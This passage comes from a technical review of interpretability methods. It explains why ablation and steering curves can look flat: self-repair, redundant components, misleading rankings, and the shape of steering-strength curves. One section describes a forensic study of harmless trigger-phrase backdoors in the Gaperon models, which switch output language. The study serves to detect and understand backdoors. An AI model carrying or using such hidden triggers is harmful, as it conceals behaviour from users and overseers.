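*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

*H* is the fall in the output, and *D* is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. *R* is the part restored by copy-suppression heads. These heads normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, and they have less to suppress once the retrieval heads are ablated. *B* is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and *N* is the effect of the final rescaling.

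The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where *D* was 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, repair was about 0.55 logits, so the output was slightly better than before the ablation. Judging by that removal curve, the heads would seem not to matter, although they had been contributing half a logit. In Pythia-12B, the output still lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits.

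Most of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads take about 1.1 logits off the correct name's lead, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model has much more suppression to release. The other heads also respond less in the larger model. When about 0.8 logits are ablated, they offset around 80 per cent of the loss that remains after the change in copy suppression at 410M, and 9 per cent at 12B.

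A removal curve that is flat in a small model and falls in a large one may therefore reflect a difference in repair, even if the heads matter equally in both. The evidence comes from a single task, though Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT, another model family.

### Backups or counterweights?

Whether self-repair makes a flat curve misleading depends on what the responding components were doing before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they were already opposing the signal. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contribution *E* of 81 later directions, which fitted a straight line:

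*E*(λ) = own + γλ

A direction with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning that its support for the verdict grows as the original signal shrinks. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the dose fell. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two held-out doses, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend.

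If this account is right, a small total effect is often an accurate measure of the component's net contribution. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the score and another component subtracts 0.8 in response. Ablating the neuron lowers the score by 0.2, which is its net contribution, whereas its direct effect of 1 overstates that contribution.

But the account may not cover all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions because each strongly promotes or suppresses words for true or false, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the model. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked to rescaling, far less than the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda suggested after studying whole heads on ordinary text.

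Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, even without an intervention, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote in five of seven model families. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as what was missing. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the best-known case of self-repair, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

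In that model, three name-mover heads write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. To find such backups, the paper measures each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again with the name movers removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary single ablation and 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model.

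As a control, the study removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the output. The figure fell to 40 per cent, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers in particular. But the researcher has to know the primary heads in advance. After a flat sweep, those heads may still be unidentified, and restoring components one at a time is a way to look for them.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested this circuit. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach had straight-line responses, and all seven were counterweights. That fits their account, but a head that opposes the signal in the intact model may still produce the right name once the name movers are removed.

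### Rankings that start with the wrong components

A flat curve may also mean that the important components are further down the ranking. Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, compared a gradient ranking with an ablation ranking in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLPs). Ye trained ten models per task on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on longer ones. A component's gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient for its weights, and its ablation score was the drop in accuracy under mean ablation.

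For reversal, the average rank correlation between gradient and measured importance was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For sorting, it was 0.32, and in one model it was −0.11. In that model, ablating two components with high gradients but little measured importance raised accuracy from 65 to 68.5 per cent, while ablating two with low gradients but high measured importance lowered it to 33 per cent. A sweep that removed heads in order of gradient, highest first, could therefore have started out flat, with a few important heads ranked near the bottom.

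These results don't carry over directly to edge attribution patching, because Ye used the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while edge attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations. The sorting figures for pruning also come from the model with the lowest correlation of the ten. Still, the experiment is a good reason to check a few low-ranked components by direct ablation before trusting a flat curve.

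When there are too many components to test individually, a researcher can ablate them in large groups and search only inside the groups that have an effect. Sovrano and colleagues report that this method found 97 per cent of the strongest coordinates with about 2 per cent of the computation needed to test every one. The method can still miss redundant pairs. If the researcher splits 100 components into two random halves, a redundant pair, A and B, lands in different halves about half of the time, and then ablating either half changes nothing.

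### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists the tests in the order a researcher should run them. Checks of the intervention and the measure come first because a fault in either one undermines every later test, and because checking them takes little work.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The intervention did nothing | Compare activations before and after, at the ablated positions | They are the same, or most were already at the replacement value |
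| 2. The measure couldn't move | Ablate the whole model, and plot the logit difference as well as accuracy | The chosen measure stays level while activations or logits change |
| 3. K or the dose was too small | Extend the sweep to every component of that kind, and try the values from partner prompts | The score moves at a larger K or dose |
| 4. The ranking was wrong | Re-rank by single ablations and by restoring single components, and compare sets of equal size | Another set has a much larger effect |
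| 5. Later components repair the damage | Repeat the removal with later components frozen at their original outputs | The score now falls |
| 6. The components are redundant | Run the keep-only sweep, then remove the set together with possible substitutes | The set works alone, and the joint removal does far more damage than the separate ones |
| 7. The components don't matter | Compare with random sets of the same size and from the same layers | None of the earlier tests finds an effect, and the set does no more than random ones |

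Freezing comes before the joint removal because backups that switch on after an ablation would pass both tests. In plain redundancy, B's output doesn't change when the researcher removes A, so freezing B makes no difference. The researcher should freeze the later heads that respond most, then repeat the test with heads that hardly respond, as Gupta and colleagues did. Freezing everything downstream would also block the ablated component's normal effects through later layers. The final rescaling needs a separate test that holds the factor *S* at its original value.

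The seventh explanation is the one left when the others fail, so the conclusion should include the limits of the search. Others can check a claim such as "Removing these 50 heads lowers the logit difference by less than 0.1 on these prompts." With only a few prompts, noise could hide a larger effect. A component that has no effect on the answer may also still contain readable information about it.

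## Does a flat curve show that control lies somewhere else?

Suppose a removal sweep over 50 attention heads stays flat, and the researcher has ruled out redundancy, a faulty ranking and the other causes described above. The researcher can say that removing these heads, at these token positions and with this kind of ablation, has no large effect on this score for these prompts. The flat curve does not show that control is distributed or lies in another layer, because the sweep did not test other parts of the model.

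### What the stronger conclusions need

If control is spread over many components, the effect should grow gradually as more components are added to the intervention. Adding them in different random orders should give nearly the same smooth curve, because no single component adds much. A thorough search should also fail to find a small set of components that produces the effect. A sweep that ends while the curve is still flat doesn't test any of these predictions.

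Before claiming that control lies in another layer or at another token position, the researcher has to repeat the intervention there and find an effect. Control may also lie in another basis, a different set of units for describing the same activations. To test that, the researcher keeps the layer and position fixed and changes the units, for example from neurons to SAE features.

A useful first step is to replace the whole activation at the site with its value on a counterfactual prompt. If the behaviour changes, the site carries the relevant signal, and the sweep probably used the wrong units or too few of them. If nothing changes, the site is probably not essential to the difference between the two prompts, although backups or cancelling effects could give the same result. The test is less informative for the residual stream in late layers, where replacing the whole activation at the last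 token will nearly always change the answer.

### Decodable, highly ranked and controlling components

Researchers often choose where to intervene by looking for components that contain the relevant information or have high attribution scores. Neither property guarantees control:

- Information is decodable from a component if a classifier can read it from the component's activation.
- A component ranks highly if its attribution score is larger than those of the others.
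- A component controls a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour.

Suppose layer 10 of a model determines that the answer will be in French. A unit at layer 20 copies this information, but no later component uses the copy. A classifier can decode the language perfectly from that unit, yet the output's gradient with respect to the unit is zero and ablating it doesn't change the output. Another unit at layer 20 adds 0.1 to a logit difference of 4, so ablating it leaves 3.9. If every other unit in the layer adds less, this unit still ranks first in the layer by attribution, because a rank compares units with each other and doesn't measure the size of their effects.

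Tiwari and colleagues measured the gap between decoding and control in their true/false experiment. Only 12 features were in the top 100 for both alignment with the truth probe and gradient sensitivity, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's reading by 24 per cent. Ablating the shared features shifted it by only 5 per cent but flipped far more of the model's answers.

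Part of this gap came from ranking features for the probe by alignment alone. Ablating 16 features chosen by activity as well as alignment flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 best-aligned features.

### A backdoor that many features detect and few control

A backdoor is a hidden response, learned in training, that a particular input triggers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. One three-word phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

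They trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, then looked for features that fire on the last token of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. To test whether the features control the output, they ablated up to ten of the best detectors together on 100 triggered prompts. They also steered with each of these features separately, at four strengths, on 100 prompts without the trigger. A classifier then labelled the language of the next 64 tokens.

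The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. "Induced" is the share of untriggered prompts that steering switched to the target language. "Suppressed" is the fall in the share of triggered prompts that continued in that language.

| Site | Best F1 | French induced | French suppressed | German induced | German suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
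| MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three sites have near-perfect detectors, but only the residual stream gives much control. This doesn't show that attention heads and MLPs are unimportant to the backdoor, because the first two rows cover only what layer 15 adds, while the residual stream contains the output of all 16 layers up to that point. Earlier work on the French trigger found that attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's tokens.

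Each number is also the best result from four SAEs at that site. In the residual stream, replacing the activations with reconstructions from two of the four SAEs destroyed the triggered behaviour before any ablation. The other two had French detectors with F1 scores of 0.999 and 0.998, but steering induced French on 89 per cent of prompts with the first and 4 per cent with the second. A researcher who had trained only the second of these would have found almost no steering effect at the site where steering can work best.

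The German results depended heavily on the type of intervention. Ablation at layer 15 removed German completely, while steering never induced it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that steering failed because German made up less than 1 per cent of the training data. But they also trained SAEs on text without triggers, and a German feature from one of these, in the residual stream at layer 15, switched 93 per cent of prompts to German. So the model could be pushed into German from that layer, and the flat result in the table was due to the features they steered with.

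### High attribution at the last layer

At layer 31, the last layer, Antoun and colleagues found three candidate features for the French trigger. Across 50 prompts, these features ranked in the top 20 by attribution score 92, 92 and 68 per cent of the time. But steering with any of them induced French on at most 3 per cent of prompts. Ablating all three left the French rate at 0.77, slightly above the 0.71 with the SAE's reconstruction alone.

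Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features belong to the output stage. In their account, the model has turned the trigger signal into ordinary preparation for French text by layer 31, and the features reflect that preparation. Most of the tokens that the best detector promotes are common French function words, which fits this account.

The explanation is plausible, but ranking in the top 20 may mean very little here. The SAEs in this comparison were trained with a target of one active feature per token. An inactive feature has an attribution score of zero, so if fewer than 20 features are active, every active one whose gradient isn't zero makes the top 20. Across all layers of both models tested, 105 of the 130 candidates made the top 20 on at least half of the prompts.

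The attribution score is also narrower than the behaviour, because it estimates only each feature's effect on the logits of some French and English words at the next token. The intervention tests measure the language of a 64-token continuation. A feature might make the first word more likely to be French without keeping the rest of the continuation in French.

The residual stream after layer 31 controls the output language even though the curve is flat. The model computes its next-token scores directly from this stream, so replacing the whole stream at every step with one from a French text would produce French. The experiment shows only that three directions within the stream have little effect on the language.

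### Features that detect and features that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give a way of predicting which features will steer well. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes when they project it straight onto the model's vocabulary. They then compute two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list.
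- The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of a token on the list. They steer once, very strongly, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Weak steering with it does nothing, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, at layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

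They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. When they kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in each steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size gave no real improvement. The test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

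AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, provides a more independent check. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, filtering features by output score raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546, a factor of 1.9. At layer 31, it raised the result from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered features with the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally reported. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 at both layers.

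These results make it risky to infer from a flat steering curve that a concept has no influence at a layer, since the researcher may have picked a feature that only detects the concept. But the two scores miss some useful features. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, yet a middle layer gave the strongest control over the backdoor in the Gaperon model. A feature can carry a decision to later layers without promoting any particular word.

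### One ablation, different tasks

A flat curve is more convincing when the same intervention has a large effect on another behaviour, because that shows the intervention works. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were looking for the internal representations that the model can put into words.

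Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the vocabulary. For each layer ℓ, they compute

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of positions with *t*′ at or after *t*. This matrix describes how a small change to the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ affects the final layer, now or later in the text. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction per token. Strengthening the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely on average to say "spider" at some point.

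Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active of these directions at every position and removed them from the residual stream. They spared the directions for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they also removed random directions over the medium range.

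Without ablation, the model answered nearly all of 50 two-step questions correctly, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On ordinary text, the ablation changed most next-token predictions much less. Across 14 tasks, the results fell into two broad groups:

- Even heavy ablation hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, finding the odd one out, or copying answers from a passage.
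- Summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding ciphers, writing sonnets, two-step reasoning and open trivia questions all fell well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The model's performance on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think writing the steps down reduces the model's need to hold them internally.

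They take the results to mean that flexible reasoning depends on these directions and that automatic processing largely doesn't. The scoring may account for some of the difference. Most of the robust tasks offer a few options or a passage to copy from, so the model can still choose the right answer from a weakened signal. Factual recall survived on multiple-choice questions but suffered when the model had to produce the answer itself. Asking for the same facts in both formats would show how much the format matters.

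Another experiment avoids much of this problem by keeping the information constant. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed the question. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into it. The pattern held across eight passages. The model must represent the passage's language in some other way when it continues the text, but the experiment doesn't locate that representation.

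Gurnee and colleagues are unsure how to interpret some of the flat results. Swapping one country for another changed the answer to match in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never did. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside this set of directions, or that the J-lens may have found the wrong directions for them.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the original paper's central claim persuasive but warns that J-lens directions are approximate, so ablating them probably removes only part of a concept. A small effect could therefore mean that much of the concept survived.

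Nanda and two collaborators also repeated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which is weak evidence that the model uses the intermediate. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker.

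The same team found directions for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which become active when Qwen reads ambiguous sentences. Ablating them had little effect. Steering against them at several positions made the model miss puns and rhymes more often, but steering at any single position had no effect. These are preliminary results on a few hand-picked prompts, and the steering may have done general damage. Still, they show how a direction that looks irrelevant under one intervention can look important under another.

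### Does finding the location help with editing?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that locating a fact in a model gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit, though many researchers have hoped it would. They located facts by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence and then restores activations at one layer to see whether the right answer returns. They also edited MLP weights at different layers to replace one fact with another. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

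These findings can both be right. Tracing tests which activations help recover the original answer, but an edit can write a new answer into the residual stream at a layer that played little part in recalling the old one. A flat ablation curve therefore doesn't rule out a successful edit at the same site.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch examined the opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where control lies. They searched for the best possible edit at a chosen set of attention heads, and found that edits to random heads could change behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. So a successful edit is weak evidence that its location normally produces the behaviour. For example, the German feature in Gaperon can switch the model to German, but that doesn't show that the trigger acts through it.

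In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues defend a narrower role for localisation. They edited the MLPs that look up facts, identified by studying the intermediate steps of recall. These edits held up better when the questions were reworded, and they made the original facts harder to retrain into the model. Localisation may therefore help edits last even if it doesn't predict which edits will work at first.

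### A flat curve beside a steep one

The best evidence that control lies elsewhere is a flat curve at one site and a steep one at another. For the comparison to be fair, both sites need the same prompts, measure and type of intervention, changes of similar size, and an equally thorough search for good components.

Gurnee and colleagues similarly compared two sets of directions at the same layers. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for each item into the part that 16 J-lens directions could reconstruct and the remainder, which held about 93 per cent of the variance. They swapped one item for another along each part, with changes of equal size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials with the J-lens part and 5 per cent with the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting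 the relevant J-lens directions, swapping it had no effect. The J-lens part's advantage comes partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's output.

Another of their experiments compares two ranges of layers and two tasks. They used 63 sentences that imply something without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name the country, or name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. They then ablated the J-lens direction for "France" in early or late layers of the range where these directions carry meaningful content:

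| Layers ablated | Asked to name the implied country | Asked to name a different country |
|---|---|---|
| Early (38–54% of the model's depth) | Almost no change | Says "France" by mistake about five times as often |
| Late (75–92%) | Less likely to say "France" | Even less likely to say "France" |

An ablation of equal size on another item from the same category had a smaller effect on the model's ability to avoid the implied answer. The flat result in the top-left cell is unusually informative because the early ablation did make the model worse at avoiding "France", and the late ablation showed that the naming score could fall. This supports the claim that naming the country depends much more on the late "France" direction than on the early one. The model may still use other early representations of France to name it.

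## What does a sweep of steering strength show?

A strength sweep measures how far a researcher has to push one chosen direction before the output changes, however many components normally write that direction. Suppose one attention head writes a "French" direction to the residual stream in one model, and fifty heads each write a fiftieth of it in another. In a removal sweep over the heads, the curve would drop at K = 1 for the first model and decline slowly for the second. But if the later layers are the same, adding α times the direction has the same effect in both models, so their strength curves are identical.

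The shape of a strength curve depends on how later layers process the added vector and on how large the vector is relative to the residual stream.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the curve for a model much simpler than a transformer. They assume that:

- the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one of them;
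- a token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts;
- the model stores a vector *h* for each context and multiplies it by a single matrix to get the logits;
- the model has learned its training data perfectly, so its probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

They build the steering direction *v* as a difference of averages, like the direction from Roman to Parisian landmarks described earlier. Since no layers come between *h* and the logits, adding α*v* changes each logit in proportion to α. It follows that the steered probability of a token *z* is

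*p*α(*z*) = *p*(*z*) exp(α*M*(*z*)) / Σ *p*(*z*′) exp(α*M*(*z*′))

Here, *M*(*z*) is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after the comparison contexts. A token's probability rises with α as long as its *M* is above the current probability-weighted average of *M* over all tokens. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high *M*, so this average keeps rising. Once it exceeds a token's *M*, that token's probability falls from then on.

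An invented example with three tokens shows the pattern. The target concept is joy, and *M* is 0 for "the", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 66% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% | over 99% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about α = 2.25 and then declines, although the word belongs to the target concept. The concept's total probability rises throughout in an S-shaped curve, so someone who plotted only "happy" might wrongly conclude that strong steering had stopped working. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that both patterns hold generally in their model. They also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it, apart from the few tokens with the highest or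 lowest *M*, whose probabilities rise or fall throughout.

Their third result is that near α = 0, cross-entropy, the average loss in predicting the next token, increases by about α²/2 times the variance of *M* averaged over contexts. In the example, the increase is about 0.0006 nats at α = 0.1 and 0.0025 at α = 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. The approximation is poor by α = 3, where it gives 0.53 nats and the actual increase is 1.58.

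In this model, steering can only raise the loss because training has already minimized it. Training does not minimize a real model's loss on every kind of text, so a small amount of steering could in principle lower the loss on some texts.

### What happens in real transformers

Unlike the simple model, a transformer normalises the residual stream before each later layer reads it and before computing the logits, so only the stream's direction affects the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the logits approach values that depend only on *v*, not on the prompt. The loss levels off at high α because the prompt no longer affects the output, but someone who saw only this plateau might think that the model had adapted to the steering.

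They tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For each concept, they averaged the residual stream over 500 texts that expressed it and 500 that didn't, then steered at every position of the prompt. Most of the tokens they plotted rose and fell as predicted, and a few kept rising. These were chosen for being among the most probable at α = 200, so they aren't a random sample.

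The loss on a million tokens of web text rose on both sides of α = 0 in every model. Another language model judged whether each concept appeared in 32 completions of each of 12 prompts. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, except in some cases where a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest *M* will dominate at high strengths. This generally held for steering at the final layer but not at intermediate layers, presumably because later layers transform the added vector.

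Judging completions can also make a real effect look flat. If steering raises a concept's probability a hundredfold, from 0.001 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a few hundred completions will still probably not contain it.

Since the peak for each token depends on the context, no single α is best for every prompt. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) supports this with a test that steered models towards or away from Chinese. Choosing a strength for each activation worked better than using a single tuned strength, especially on tokens unlike those used for tuning.

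### One neuron, a trigger and a collapse

The theory gives the general shape of the curve but not the strength at which a behaviour switches or the text breaks down. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a way to locate both points when steering with one MLP neuron. Such a neuron always writes the same vector *v* to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Liu adds a further *t* copies of *v* to the stream *r*, so *t* is the steering strength. Its size relative to the stream is

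*g* = *t*‖*v*‖ / ‖*r*‖ = *t* / *B*, where *B* = ‖*r*‖ / ‖*v*‖.

The double bars mean length, so *B* is the strength at which the added vector is as long as the stream itself.

For most neurons, *v* is almost at right angles to *r*. The stream and the added vector therefore form the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the steered stream is the hypotenuse. The cosine of the angle θ between the steered stream and *v* is the side along *v* divided by the hypotenuse:

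cos θ = *t*‖*v*‖ / √(‖*r*‖² + *t*²‖*v*‖²) = *g* / √(1 + *g*²)

This cosine starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the added vector becomes much larger than the stream. Liu uses it to measure how far the neuron has turned the model's state, because later layers respond to the stream's direction. The trigger is the cosine at which the behaviour switches, and the ceiling is the cosine at which the text collapses into repetition. The neuron can control the behaviour only if the trigger is below the ceiling, and Liu calls the range between them the control window.

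Measured cosines matched the formula to two decimal places in six models. This confirms that the vectors are close to perpendicular, but the match follows from geometry and would hold even for a neuron that controlled nothing.

In Qwen3-4B, one neuron in layer 25 makes the model answer English questions in Chinese. Its window runs from a trigger at cosine 0.32 to a ceiling at 0.84 (*g* of about 0.34 to 1.55). In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron in layer 19 makes the model multiply instead of add, so that it would complete "3+4=" with 12. The switch happens at a cosine between 0.3 and 0.4, and the ceiling is again 0.84. The arithmetic case needs no judge, because the answer can be checked against the product.

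Liu compared each neuron with ten random neurons from the same layer that had a similar *B*. At their best settings, the two chosen neurons switched the behaviour for every prompt, while none of the random neurons switched it for any. The language neuron worked even with an instruction in the prompt to answer only in English.

### Why the same sweep can break one model and control another

To find typical ceilings, Liu steered with 24 random neurons in each of eight models and recorded the value of *g* at which the text collapsed. The averages for seven of the models ranged from 1.37 to 1.79. For Gemma-3-4B, the average was 0.31. The formula turns these collapse points into ceilings:

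1.5 / √(1 + 1.5²) = 0.83

0.31 / √(1 + 0.31²) = 0.30

The trigger for switching language or arithmetic is also about 0.30, so the same sweep should have very different results in the two kinds of model:

| *g* | cos θ | Model that collapses at *g* = 1.5 | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | No switch | No switch |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | Switch begins | Text collapses |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | Switched, text still readable | Text has collapsed |
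| 1.5 | 0.83 | Text collapses | Text has collapsed |

The Gemma column is a prediction, because Liu reports no neuron in that model that switches language or arithmetic.

Liu attributes Gemma's low ceiling to nearly all the length of its residual stream lying along a single dimension. If that dimension held 95 per cent of the squared length, the rest of the stream would have √0.05, or about 22 per cent, of the total length. An added vector 0.31 times as long as the whole stream would then be longer than everything outside that dimension. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one model. Phi-3.5-mini also has a fairly concentrated stream, yet it collapses at 1.38, much like the other models.

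Gemma also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which can produce a flat curve even at extreme settings. When Liu set the activations of four Gemma neurons to values as extreme as ±80, the cosine never exceeded 0.19, and the text remained readable. Adding the vector directly to the stream raised the cosine to about 0.9. A sweep that raises only the neuron's activation could therefore cover an enormous range while barely changing the model's state.

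### How well the window predicts control

As Liu acknowledges, the claim that control requires a trigger below the ceiling is nearly true by definition. The account is therefore useful only if it predicts the trigger and the ceiling before anyone steers the model. Liu tested it on 15 neurons in five models and recorded each prediction in advance. All 15 neurons were linked to refusing requests, so the test did not cover neurons linked to language or arithmetic.

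The predictions of whether a neuron would have a window were right for 11 of the 15 neurons. Ten had one, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 10, and one extra correct answer is very weak evidence that the predictions were better than guessing.

Liu puts more weight on the predicted ceilings, which were wrong by 0.14 on average. The average error was also 0.14 for the 12 neurons outside Gemma that had both a predicted and a measured ceiling. Guessing 0.83 for all 12, the value for a collapse at *g* = 1.5, would have given the same average error. The test therefore supports the claim that Gemma collapses much earlier than the other models, but it doesn't show that the method can tell which neurons within the other models have higher ceilings.

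The triggers were harder to predict. Liu expected 0.45 for nearly all of these neurons, but the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. Liu also treats a neuron as having no trigger if it never changes the behaviour at any readable strength. Liu set this rule in advance, but it makes the theory harder to refute because such neurons don't count against it.

### Putting strengths on a common scale

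The ratio *g* is one of several ways to normalise strength. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) adds a vector of length λ*r̄*/√*d*, where *r̄* is the average length of the activation and *d* is the number of values in it. For a stream of 4,096 values, λ = 1 means a vector 1/64 as long as the stream, whereas *g* = 1 means one equally long, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

Dividing steering strength by the stream's length removes much of the difference between models, though equal normalised strengths can still have different effects. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the strength that produced half of the full effect in several models. It was 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. Across six sweeps, the largest value was 479 times the smallest before normalisation and 21.7 times the smallest afterwards. Without the Gemma sweep, the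 normalised values agreed within a factor of 2.7.

### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists describe a drug's response curve by its potency and its efficacy. A drug is more potent if a lower dose produces a given effect, usually half the maximum. Efficacy is the largest effect the drug can produce. Steering-strength curves have the same two properties, and a measurement at one strength can't separate them.

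Suppose a steering direction works on a model in ordinary chat, and a researcher then tests it in two agents, which are systems where a model uses tools over several steps. Suppose also that each effect follows the invented formula *E* = *E*max × α / (α + α₅₀), where α is the steering strength, *E*max is the maximum effect, and α₅₀ is the strength that gives half the maximum effect.

| α | Chat (*E*max = 1, α₅₀ = 4) | Agent A (*E*max = 1, α₅₀ = 12) | Agent B (*E*max = 0.5, α₅₀ = 4) |
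|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

At α = 4, both agents show half the effect seen in chat. In agent A, the direction has lost potency, so increasing α will recover most of the effect. In agent B, it has lost efficacy, so increasing α will not raise the effect above 0.5.

Researchers had summarised how well steering transfers from chat to agents as a single ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. Pinto recomputed this ratio at many strengths. In all five sweeps that allowed the comparison, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so the same model could appear to resist steering or to amplify it, depending on the strength chosen.

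The ratio can also be near 1 even when potency has changed, and in opposite directions for different models. Llama needed more strength in the agent than in chat to reach half the effect (5.9 compared with 4.8), while Qwen2.5-7B needed less (20.6 compared with 33.0). Yet at one of the higher strengths tested for each model, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.04, because effects near the top of both curves are close to their maximum. Residual stream vectors were somewhat shorter in the agents, which should have made a given α more effective in both models, so this can't explain Llama's result. But Llama was the only model that clearly needed more strength in the agent, and the confidence interval for that change includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths.

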